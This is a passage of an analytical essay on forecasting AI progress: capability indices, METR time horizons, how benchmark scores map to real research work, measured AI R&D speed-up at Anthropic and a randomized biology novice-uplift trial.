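Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They extended the trend three years to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4, which is higher than GPT-5 by about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Few people have a feel for what a capability of 4.4 means, so they also converted it into a time horizon. Their formula, with the horizon in minutes, is

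$$\text{horizon} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

The paper forecasts a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The 17-week figure is hard to reproduce, because putting a capability score of 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks around the clock. The paper also gives two doubling times for horizons when capability grows by 0.55 a year, about five months in the text and four in a footnote. These differences matter less than they seem to, because a change of only 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by 45%.

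The interval is probably too narrow. Its upper end is about 11.5 times its lower end. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone, which Ho and colleagues put at 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, would produce a range of almost exactly that size over three years. The interval therefore does not also account for errors in the conversion to a horizon, models that land above or below the trend, or a change in the trend itself.

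A line fitted to models released before September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. That date was chosen as a hard case, so a slight miss is a fairly good result, but this is only one test of the trend on past data.

The scale has other weaknesses that affect forecasts:

- Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of their scores are on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these tests, which would make forecasts for them too pessimistic.
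- A benchmark counts as one benchmark whatever its size. If someone split it into two similar halves, it would get double the weight, although no new data had been added.
- One number can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their capability scores predict, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench.

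Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found that two numbers explained most of the variation. The first was close to general capability. The second, which he named "Claudiness", reflected strong coding combined with weak vision and maths. Which company is likely to hold the record therefore matters when forecasting next year's score on a coding test.

### From the index to a time horizon

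METR takes time to measure a new model's horizon and sometimes skips a model. Companies usually publish benchmark scores on release day, so an index built from those scores can give an early estimate of a horizon that METR hasn't measured.

The usual mapping is a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon:

$$\ln H = a + bC + \varepsilon$$

The logarithm makes the errors multiplicative. A residual $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 means the real horizon is 35% longer than the line predicts, whether the prediction is ten minutes or ten hours. For GPT-5, the formula from Ho and colleagues gives a horizon of about three hours, while METR's original figure was 2 hours 17 minutes.

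Even with the R² of 0.85 that they found, predictions of a model's horizon would typically be off by a factor of about 1.8. This assumes that the models' horizons are spread evenly on a log scale between GPT-4's 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, two of the values that Lee lists. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size equals more than three months of progress.

The combined index beat most single benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had at least five models in common with METR's data, and those 18 had a median R² of 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R² on the held-out models, meaning it predicted worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. This is surprising because METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but with only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues warn that very high correlations are easy to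 get with so few.

A line fitted to METR's horizons also reproduces any bias in them. ErnestScribbler calculated that taking failed human attempts into account would make the horizons 28 to 47% longer. The regression can't correct for this because it predicts the horizon METR will report, which may differ from the length of task the model can do.

### Predicting Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, a forecaster tried to predict the horizons of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex soon after their release, before METR published them. The two models had few scores on the benchmarks in the ECI, so the forecaster added four newer benchmarks and refitted the scale. The forecaster then ran a regression on ten benchmarks of reasoning or agentic work, using the eight recent models with a METR horizon and giving more weight to the more capable ones.

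The new models, Codex and Opus, had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a computer's command line. Codex scored 65% on it and Opus scored 63%. But Opus also scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that was the hardest benchmark according to the fit. That score raised Opus's predicted horizon far above the 7.9 hours that the forecaster's Twitter followers expected on average.

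The forecaster didn't believe this prediction because companies tend to publish the benchmarks their models do best on, and Anthropic's models had slightly underperformed such predictions before. The forecaster's own guesses were 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 hours for Codex.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, and an appendix dated 20 February reported a new fit. Gemini also had an outstanding score on ARC-AGI-2, so the refit lowered that benchmark's estimated difficulty and raised SWE-Bench Pro's. Codex now came out slightly ahead of Opus, and Gemini was well ahead of both, with a predicted horizon of 11 hours.

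Opus's test scores were the same as two weeks earlier, but adding one more model had changed the estimated difficulty of the tests Opus had taken. The same problem arose in the three-model example, where a small change in Y's score moved Z. A new model's index score can be provisional for months, until enough other models have taken the same tests.

METR first estimated Opus's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected it to 12. The first estimate is the fairer comparison because the forecaster had fitted the line to horizons from before the correction. Compared with that estimate, the personal guess of 8.7 hours was 40% too low. The second fit, which put Opus well below 11 hours, was also too low.

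METR's measurement is too imprecise to settle whether the forecaster should have trusted the first fit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the lower end of the measurement's 95% interval at 5.3 hours, below both the Twitter followers' guess and the forecaster's own.

### Predicting Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which adds results from its internal benchmarks. It published the index only as a chart, in its report on Claude Mythos Preview and again with Opus 4.7. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a 2026 post by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, read the values off the chart and fitted a line relating them to the logarithm of METR's time horizons. For the 50% horizon, the R² was above 0.99.

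| Model | Predicted 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's later 50% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours | none found |
| Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours | at least 16 hours |

The post says METR's results for both models were still to come, so these appear to be genuine predictions. It also says METR probably wouldn't report values this high, because its suite had so few long tasks.

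METR's May 2026 figure for an early version of Mythos Preview is only a lower bound, so it is as consistent with 17 or 170 hours as with the predicted 40.3. The 80% predictions are much easier to check, because METR's tasks can still measure horizons of 2.6 and 5.5 hours.

### Why a fit of 0.99 proves little

The index and the horizon both rise over time, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated. For example, a growing child's height would also fit the logarithm of METR's horizons quite well.

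To see how strong this effect is, suppose that capability and log horizon each follow a straight line over time, with some scatter:

$$C = c_0 + gt + u, \qquad \ln H = h_0 + kt + v$$

Assume that the scatter terms $u$ and $v$ have nothing to do with each other. A model that is unusually capable for its release date is then no more likely to have an unusually long horizon. If the scatter in each series has a standard deviation one tenth as large as the spread caused by the trend, the R² between capability and log horizon is

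$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + 0.1^2}\right)^2 \approx 0.98$$

The index in this example adds no information beyond the release date, yet its R² is still 0.98. In a small sample, chance could easily raise that above 0.99.

None of these R² values shows whether the index contains information about particular models, which someone predicting the horizon of a new release needs. A better test is to compare the index with the release date as predictors of the same horizons. Another is to check whether models above the capability trend are also above the horizon trend. If they are, the index does contain that information.

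Even if the relationship is real, a near-perfect fit leaves more uncertainty than most people would expect. The standard deviation of the error for a new model with capability $C$ is

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(C-\bar{C})^2}{\sum (C_i - \bar{C})^2}}$$

where $s$ is the typical scatter around the line, $n$ is the number of models in the fit and $\bar{C}$ is their average capability. The last term grows as the new model gets further from the old ones. Take eight models with horizons evenly spaced on a log scale from 4 minutes to 12 hours, and an R² of 0.99. For a new model with a predicted horizon of 40 hours, the 95% prediction interval is about 21 to 76 hours.

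That calculation also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the last measured model and that the index value is exact. The February episode is a good reason to doubt the second assumption.

### METR's new set of tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the suite METR had expanded in January "nearly saturated". The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses a new suite, a modelling method called MCI, and diagnostics for the time horizons. It estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months.

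At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month doubling time. On the line from Ho and colleagues, tenfold growth corresponds to 0.63 units of capability a year. That is inside their interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so someone using the 2025 index would have expected roughly the faster doubling time.

Horizons from the new suite can't simply be added to a regression fitted to the old ones. Some models must be measured on both suites, just as when linking two benchmarks. When METR changed suites in January, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, and most of the new values were inside the old confidence intervals. It left out the others, for example because they were no longer available or were far from the frontier when released.

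This makes the 40.3-hour prediction for Mythos Preview hard to check even now. If the suites were comparable, the figure of one working week reported for the newer GPT-6 Astra would suggest that 40 hours was too high for a model from the previous spring. Checking the prediction would require running Mythos Preview on the new tasks.

Newsroom America reports that models also did worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. A straight line fitted to coding tasks may therefore not fit the rest of the new suite.

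### Does the scale measure distance?

Some critics accept that an index like the ECI puts models in roughly the right order, but deny that the distances between their scores mean anything. If they are right, it makes no sense to say that one improvement was twice as large as another, or that progress has sped up.

The distances on the scale come from the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose because it is simple and roughly matches how scores behave. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 88% to 95%. The scores can't show that these improvements are equal, and another S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well and give different distances.

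IQ tests have the same problem. The gaps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are both 15 points because of how psychologists constructed the scale, but nobody knows whether the two gaps represent the same difference in intelligence.

A change of scale can make an acceleration disappear. Suppose the best models in three successive years have capabilities of 1, 2 and 4, so the second increase is twice the first. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each value gives 0, 1 and 2, which keeps the models in the same order but makes progress steady.

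Time horizons may not avoid this problem, even though hours are a real unit, because each doubling in human time may not be an equal step for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It estimated the curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time from the data, rather than assuming a straight line.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task was not much harder for the models than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When models improving at their usual pace passed through the flat region, their horizons could double quickly, which could look like a burst of progress. His horizon estimates also predicted held-out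 results better than the standard estimates did.

The best reply to the critics is that a forecast of a specific outcome doesn't need true distances. If $g$ is any rescaling of the reading $X$ that keeps the models in the same order without ties, then

$$P(Y \geq y \mid X = x) = P\big(Y \geq y \mid g(X) = g(x)\big)$$

because knowing $g(x)$ is the same as knowing $x$. A mapping that is flexible enough will give the same forecast on either scale. To predict whether a new model's horizon will exceed four hours, it is enough to know what happened with earlier models that had about the same index score.

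Predicting from past models of similar capability works well when such models exist. Forecasts about the frontier usually concern a model more capable than any past one, so the choice of scale matters again. Suppose the best models of the last three years had capabilities of 1, 2 and 4. A forecaster who repeats the last increase predicts 6 for next year. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same capabilities are 0, 1 and 2, so the same method predicts 3, which converts back to 8. The forecaster can't tell from the data which forecast is better until next year's model arrives.

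Ho and colleagues gave their method no information about dates, yet capability on their index still rose in nearly a straight line over time. That is a good practical reason to extrapolate on this scale rather than another. The evidence would be stronger if benchmarks were independent of the models they test, but people write harder tests when models beat the old ones, which may partly explain the steady rise.

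So the objection only slightly weakens forecasts within the range of past models, but it weakens claims about the speed of progress much more. One such claim comes from METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress on Anthropic's own index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

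That interval allows for noise in the data, but a different scale could move the whole range. METR's broader estimate of 1.3 to 3 times is more cautious. METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

### Predicting a score from a description

All these methods need at least a few scores. Before any model has been run on a new benchmark, forecasters have only the description of the test. They can't estimate its difficulty or slope, so they can't use the index to predict anything about it.

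Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested how well language models can predict a score from only a description of the test. They collected 2,290 published results and described each test and how the researchers had run it, leaving out dataset names and all results. The models then predicted each score on a scale from 0 to 100. To make sure the models couldn't have seen the answers in training, the team used 1,523 results from papers published in 2025.

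| Method | Average error on the 2025 results |
|---|---|
| Guessing the average score every time | 23.0 points |
| Using the scores of tests with similar descriptions | 21.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 14.6 points |

GPT-5 predicted results from 2023 and 2024 about equally well, which suggests that it wasn't relying on remembered scores. It was also about as accurate on new datasets as on established ones. On its high-confidence predictions, the average error fell to 9.9 points. On a subset that human experts also attempted, GPT-5's average error was 13.6 points and the experts' was 19.6.

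An average error of 14.6 points is still large. If the errors are roughly normal, the standard deviation is about 18 points, so when the predicted score is 65%, there is about a 21% chance that the real score is 80% or more. Maths benchmarks were among the harder ones to predict, so the error for a benchmark like FrontierMath could be larger.

These predictions also have no lead time, because GPT-5 was estimating how existing models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done on a test. Forecasting a future score would require adding an estimate of progress, which has its own error.

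For forecasting, having a language model predict scores from a benchmark's description is mainly useful as a baseline. Running a current model on 500 tasks gives its score with a standard error of about 2 points, so even one real result is far better than a description for judging current scores. But predicting from a description takes almost no resources. If a mapping that uses early scores can't predict later ones better than a language model that has only read about the test, the early scores aren't improving the forecast.

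## From test scores to real work

The methods so far predict one test result from another. People who use these forecasts mostly want to know about work, such as how much of a programmer's or researcher's job an AI model will be able to do next year. Predicting this requires a mapping from test scores to results on the job, and until September 2026 very little public data existed to fit one.

### What the mapping needs

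Every past case has to pair a model's test score with the same model's results at real work. Suppose a model has a time horizon of $H$ on a benchmark and a horizon of $W$ on the job, both at the same success rate. The simplest mapping assumes a fixed ratio between them:

$$W = \frac{H}{k}$$

A forecaster can estimate the gap $k$ from one model with both measurements. Finding out whether $k$ stays the same as models improve requires several models from different dates, with job results measured the same way each time.

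If $k$ is constant, real work trails the benchmark by a fixed delay. A gap of 8 is three doublings, so with horizons that double every four months, agents would reach a given task length on the job a year after reaching it on the benchmark. If $k$ grows, the delay grows too, and a forecast that uses today's gap will be too early.

Both horizons also have to be timed with people who work at the same speed. If $H$ is timed with newcomers and $W$ with regular employees who are ten times as fast, the two horizons will differ by a factor of 10 even for a model that does equally well on both sets of tasks.

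### Figures from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published the first detailed series on how agents do with tasks that a company's own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, covered January to July. A November report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
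|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both the success rates and the task lengths are estimates. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and sorted the rest by how long a person would probably have taken. Leaving out the uncertain cases may make the agents look better than they are, because work that is hard to judge is often also hard to do.

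OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the two reports don't form one continuous series. Including work done with human help would also make a success rate look much higher, because more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the September report involved at least one human intervention.

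The averages also combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

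We can roughly convert the table into time horizons with METR's logistic curve. Treat each band as a single task length, 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 hours for the second (the middle of each band on a log scale), and draw the curve through the two points for each month:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
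| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about a year and a half |

Over these seven months, the 50% point moved a long way and the 80% point hardly moved. Success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter. The 80% values are shaky, though, because they come from extending a line through two points to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data.

A success rate can rise without the model improving. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, the rates above would give an average of 52%. With 70% monitoring, the average would be 63%, even if no agent had improved. Researchers may also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, in which case the table understates the improvement.

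The median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices, also rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. Some of the increase came from doing more work and some from using more expensive models. This is another case of the elicitation problem. Comparing a benchmark score from a modest setup with job results from an expensive one will underestimate the gap between benchmark and job performance.

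Completing tasks is only part of doing research. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent.

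Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers only one period, so a forecaster can use it to estimate the size of the gap but not to tell whether the gap is growing.

### A gap of 33 to 41 times

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used both companies' figures to argue that popular charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do on the job. He started from the relationship between the ECI and the time horizon, with a rule of thumb that five more ECI points double the 80% horizon. He then compared the horizons this implies with the ones in the companies' data:

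| Company | 80% horizon on real tasks | Horizon inferred from the ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | about 9 hours | 33 times |
| Google | 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 times |

The inferred horizons here are simply his gaps multiplied by his real-task horizons.

Naam had already adjusted the OpenAI figure. He raised the success rates to allow for failures that weren't the model's fault, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break. The 16 minutes calculated from the two bands above includes no such adjustment, so the match is partly luck. Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

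His second claim, which matters more for forecasting, is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening.

The most obvious reply is that the two sides of the comparison may measure human time differently, since METR times generally skilled people rather than experts on the project. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to 10, which would reduce his gaps to as little as 3.3 and 4.1. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Adjusting by that range would reduce the OpenAI gap to between 2 and 7.

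Whether the correction applies depends on whose time OpenAI estimated. If its estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, most of the gap could come from timing different kinds of people. If they are for a capable outsider, no correction is needed and the full factor of 33 remains. Timing both kinds of people on a sample of OpenAI's tasks would settle this and would be fairly cheap compared with what the company spends on agents.

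The size of the gap also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. An agent needs to be very reliable on short tasks to have a long 80% horizon, and real work can fail for many reasons that have little to do with length, such as a missing permission or an unclear request. At a 50% success rate, the two-band calculation gave a horizon of 2.2 hours. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, the gap at 50% is about 18 times, which is still large but roughly half of Naam's.

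Even a 33-fold gap doesn't prevent forecasting if it stays constant. It equals about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam himself notes that seven doublings would make up even a 100-fold difference.

Whether the gap stays constant depends on the success rate. At the 50% level, the OpenAI horizon doubled in about five months. If benchmark horizons double every four months, the gap grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, which is close to constant given how rough these numbers are. At the 80% level, the gap would grow about fivefold a year, from 33 to nearly 170, and a forecaster who assumed it was constant would be badly wrong. So the disagreement is largely about which success rate matters. A 50% rate may be good enough if someone checks every result and can rerun failed tasks, but not if a failure is expensive or hard to notice.

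Naam's comparison is a strong argument against treating a nine-hour benchmark horizon as equivalent to nine hours of somebody's job. His evidence that real progress is slow is much weaker. It covers only a few months at one company and depends on the part of the curve where that company's data are hardest to interpret.

### Work that is hard to check

METR's researchers listed several ways in which their original tasks differ from real work, and Witkin builds his criticism on that list in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgments. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with another agent. Few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Lee adds that workplace goals can change halfway through a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about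 whether someone did the job well.

Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR's own warning is that benchmark tasks differ in kind from real work, and those differences could shrink or grow. OpenAI's agents did get better at staff tasks while benchmark scores were rising. But the fact that both improved together is weak evidence of a stable relationship, so someone has to test directly whether agents can do the kind of work the benchmarks leave out.

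For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored, Newsroom America reports. The researchers found none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models improved somewhat at designing evaluations. METR called the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless models can meet the bar without producing useful designs.

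A forecaster can't do much with these results yet. Two verbal grades a year apart show a direction but not a rate, and nobody knows how many steps separate "borderline" from an evaluation that METR would use. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. An expert also has to grade every data point, whereas a computer can mark a coding task thousands of times at almost no cost.

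AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more realistic test. The team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

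The logs show possible reasons for this. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day, and when their own AI reviewers found problems, they mostly added caveats instead of trying something else. They also spent less than half of their budget for model use.

Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the failures are specific enough to be informative. A benchmark with a quick automatic score would rarely reveal that an agent drops good ideas on weak evidence, because the agent could see from its score that it was making a mistake.

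On some other work, agents do better than a simple reading of their time horizons would predict. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and at predicting what an adversary would do. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the examples of agents writing a web browser or a C compiler. The results were imperfect, but the same work would take a person weeks or months.

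So $k$ can be below 1 for a compiler with a full set of tests and above 30 for the mix of tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand out, and a single ratio can't describe both. A mapping to real work needs to include how easily someone can check the result. OpenAI's breakdown by kind of task is a start, although it doesn't sort tasks by how easy they are to check.

### A laboratory trial

In one biology case, high test scores did not carry over to real work. By 2025, language models did well on written biology benchmarks, and many people worried that the models could teach beginners dangerous laboratory skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether the models helped beginners in a laboratory.

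Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know which group a participant was in.

| Result | With language models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
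| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have reduced success somewhat or increased it a lot.

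The first row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks because it corresponds to about four people in one group and five in the other. If the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time. The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

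The outcome also depends on the people using the model. A benchmark measures how a model answers the right questions, but a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask, may not recognise a wrong answer, and still has to transfer liquids by hand. A later model could score much higher on the same written tests without helping with that manual work.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, and participants used models from that time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is a single, old measurement. Using it to forecast results for late-2026 models would require a second trial, for the same reason that one measurement of $k$ isn't enough to determine whether $k$ is changing.

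### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research is one kind of real work that could affect all the other forecasts. If AI models speed it up, the growth rates in every mapping will be too low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure that speedup.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the study. Anthropic gave them scores for its internal models, data on training compute and efficiency, surveys, and about 15 staff interviews, according to thezvi, a newsletter that quotes the report at length. The main result was the 1.9-fold faster rise in Anthropic's index mentioned earlier, and METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

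METR limited this conclusion to "well-specified tasks" because the index measures those, so the study doesn't map test scores to real work. It uses the scores to measure the output of Anthropic's research.

The researchers then asked how much of the speed-up came from AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports their best guess as about 80%. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one.) The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted.

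The 80% matters because Anthropic has promised to have specific safeguards in place by the time its AI doubles the pace of research progress. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was, just short of doubling. But Cotra thinks Anthropic has probably reached that threshold already. The total speedup could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the evidence is too imprecise to show whether AI has already doubled the pace.

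Staff gave much higher numbers. In informal polls and interviews, people using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are often poor judges of their own productivity, but the two figures can both be roughly right. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

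$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12}$$

This equals 2 when $f$ is about 55%. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 2.2, because the other 45% would take as long as before. OpenAI expects the same effect at its own labs, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' effort. Any estimate of the pace of research based on productivity on single tasks therefore has to include the tasks that AI doesn't speed up.

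Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a real concern for a study of how to speed up AI research. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment, and according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

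The evidence that METR could publish has other explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, redraws the chart of index scores and finds that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. A forecaster who prefers this fit should expect less progress next year than METR's line implies, because the jump would not repeat. Naam argues that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

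OpenAI's own index rose by 16.4 points a year after August 2025, while Epoch AI measured a rise of 14 points a year across the frontier since late 2024. The comparison is loose because the two use different benchmarks, but it shows little sign of a doubling of the growth rate. A forecaster might reasonably use a faster growth rate for Anthropic than for the industry, with a wide range around both.

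### Benchmark saturation plus gaps

When there are too few past cases to fit a mapping from benchmark scores to real work, forecasters can divide the gap between the two into parts and estimate each one. Lifland, Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch did this in *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI takes over its own development. They forecast when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the coding in AI research as well as a company's best engineers, but much faster and more cheaply. The definition doesn't include deciding which research to do.

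The method has three steps:

1. extend the trend in RE-Bench scores to estimate when models will saturate it
2. list what a model that saturates RE-Bench would still be unable to do, and estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the current pace of progress
3. shorten those months to allow for AI speeding up its own development

A simulation draws a random value for each quantity thousands of times and adds them up, which gives a distribution of dates. The parts differ a lot in how much evidence stands behind them:

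| Part of the forecast | What data can contribute | What the forecaster has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Saturating RE-Bench | scores of past models | the ceiling, and whether the trend will continue |
| Much longer tasks | METR's doubling times | how long a horizon the job requires |
| Large, complex codebases | little | almost everything |
| Working without ready-made feedback | METR's judgment tasks, since November 2026 | almost everything |
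| Several connected projects at once | little | almost everything |
| Specialised skills | OpenAI's success rates by kind of task | how far those rates have to rise |
| Lower cost and higher speed | past falls in price | how far prices have to fall |
| Gaps nobody thought of | nothing | everything |
| AI speeding up research | METR's study of Anthropic | how the speed-up will change |

Some of this evidence did not exist in 2025, when the original forecasters had to rely on judgment for even more of the list. Even the first row is uncertain. When Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated RE-Bench scores from eight models, their interval for when AI would merely match the expert baseline was nearly eight years wide.

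An invented example shows how much the remaining choices matter. Suppose there are four gaps, each with a median of 6 months and an 80% interval of 2 to 18 months:

| Assumption | Median time to close all four | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One after another, with independent errors | about 30 months | 17 to 57 months |
| One after another, with the same error in all four | 24 months | 8 to 72 months |
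| All at the same time, with independent errors | about 14 months | 7 to 32 months |

With independent errors, the total is longer than four times six because a gap can exceed its estimate by much more than it can fall short of it. A shared error is probably more realistic, since faster AI progress would close every gap sooner, and it makes the interval much wider. Election forecasts have the same problem when several states share a polling error.

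The last row shows a weakness in adding up gaps. AI developers start teaching models to handle large codebases before they finish teaching them to handle long tasks. If all the gaps close in parallel, the slowest one determines the date, and adding them would double the estimate. A forecaster can avoid this by defining each gap as the extra time needed after the previous one has closed. But that extra time is even harder to estimate than the gap itself, because nobody has observed it.

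The third step has just as large an effect. If research moves twice as fast, 30 months of work takes 15. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic, it takes 10 to 23 months. These estimates assume that the speed-up stays constant and applies to the gaps as much as to benchmark scores. METR's caution about well-specified tasks is a reason to doubt the second assumption, since most of the gaps involve poorly specified work.

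Critics can fairly say that the simulation makes guesses look like measurements. Running it ten thousand times removes random error but doesn't make the inputs more accurate. The choice of gaps is also a judgment, and it affects the forecast: adding two more gaps makes the date later, while treating two of them as the same problem makes it earlier.

The defence is that any forecast of automated research contains these judgments anyway. An expert who only names a year has also guessed when AI will be able to work without feedback, but nobody else can examine that guess. If forecasters estimate each gap separately, two who disagree by five years can find out which gap causes the disagreement, and they can revise one estimate on new evidence without redoing the rest.

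This is a good defence of the method as a way to organise a disagreement, but it doesn't justify trusting the dates. No AI has closed the gap yet, so forecasters can't check their estimates of its size against past results.

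## How past forecasts turned out

People have been publishing forecasts of benchmark scores for years, and enough of the target dates have passed to judge how accurate the forecasts were. Nobody can yet do the same for forecasts of automated AI research.

### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform that rewards accurate forecasters. Participants predicted the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June 2022, and on the same date in each of the next three years. They gave whole probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their intervals as well as their central forecasts. For the first date, two of the four results fell outside the 90% intervals:

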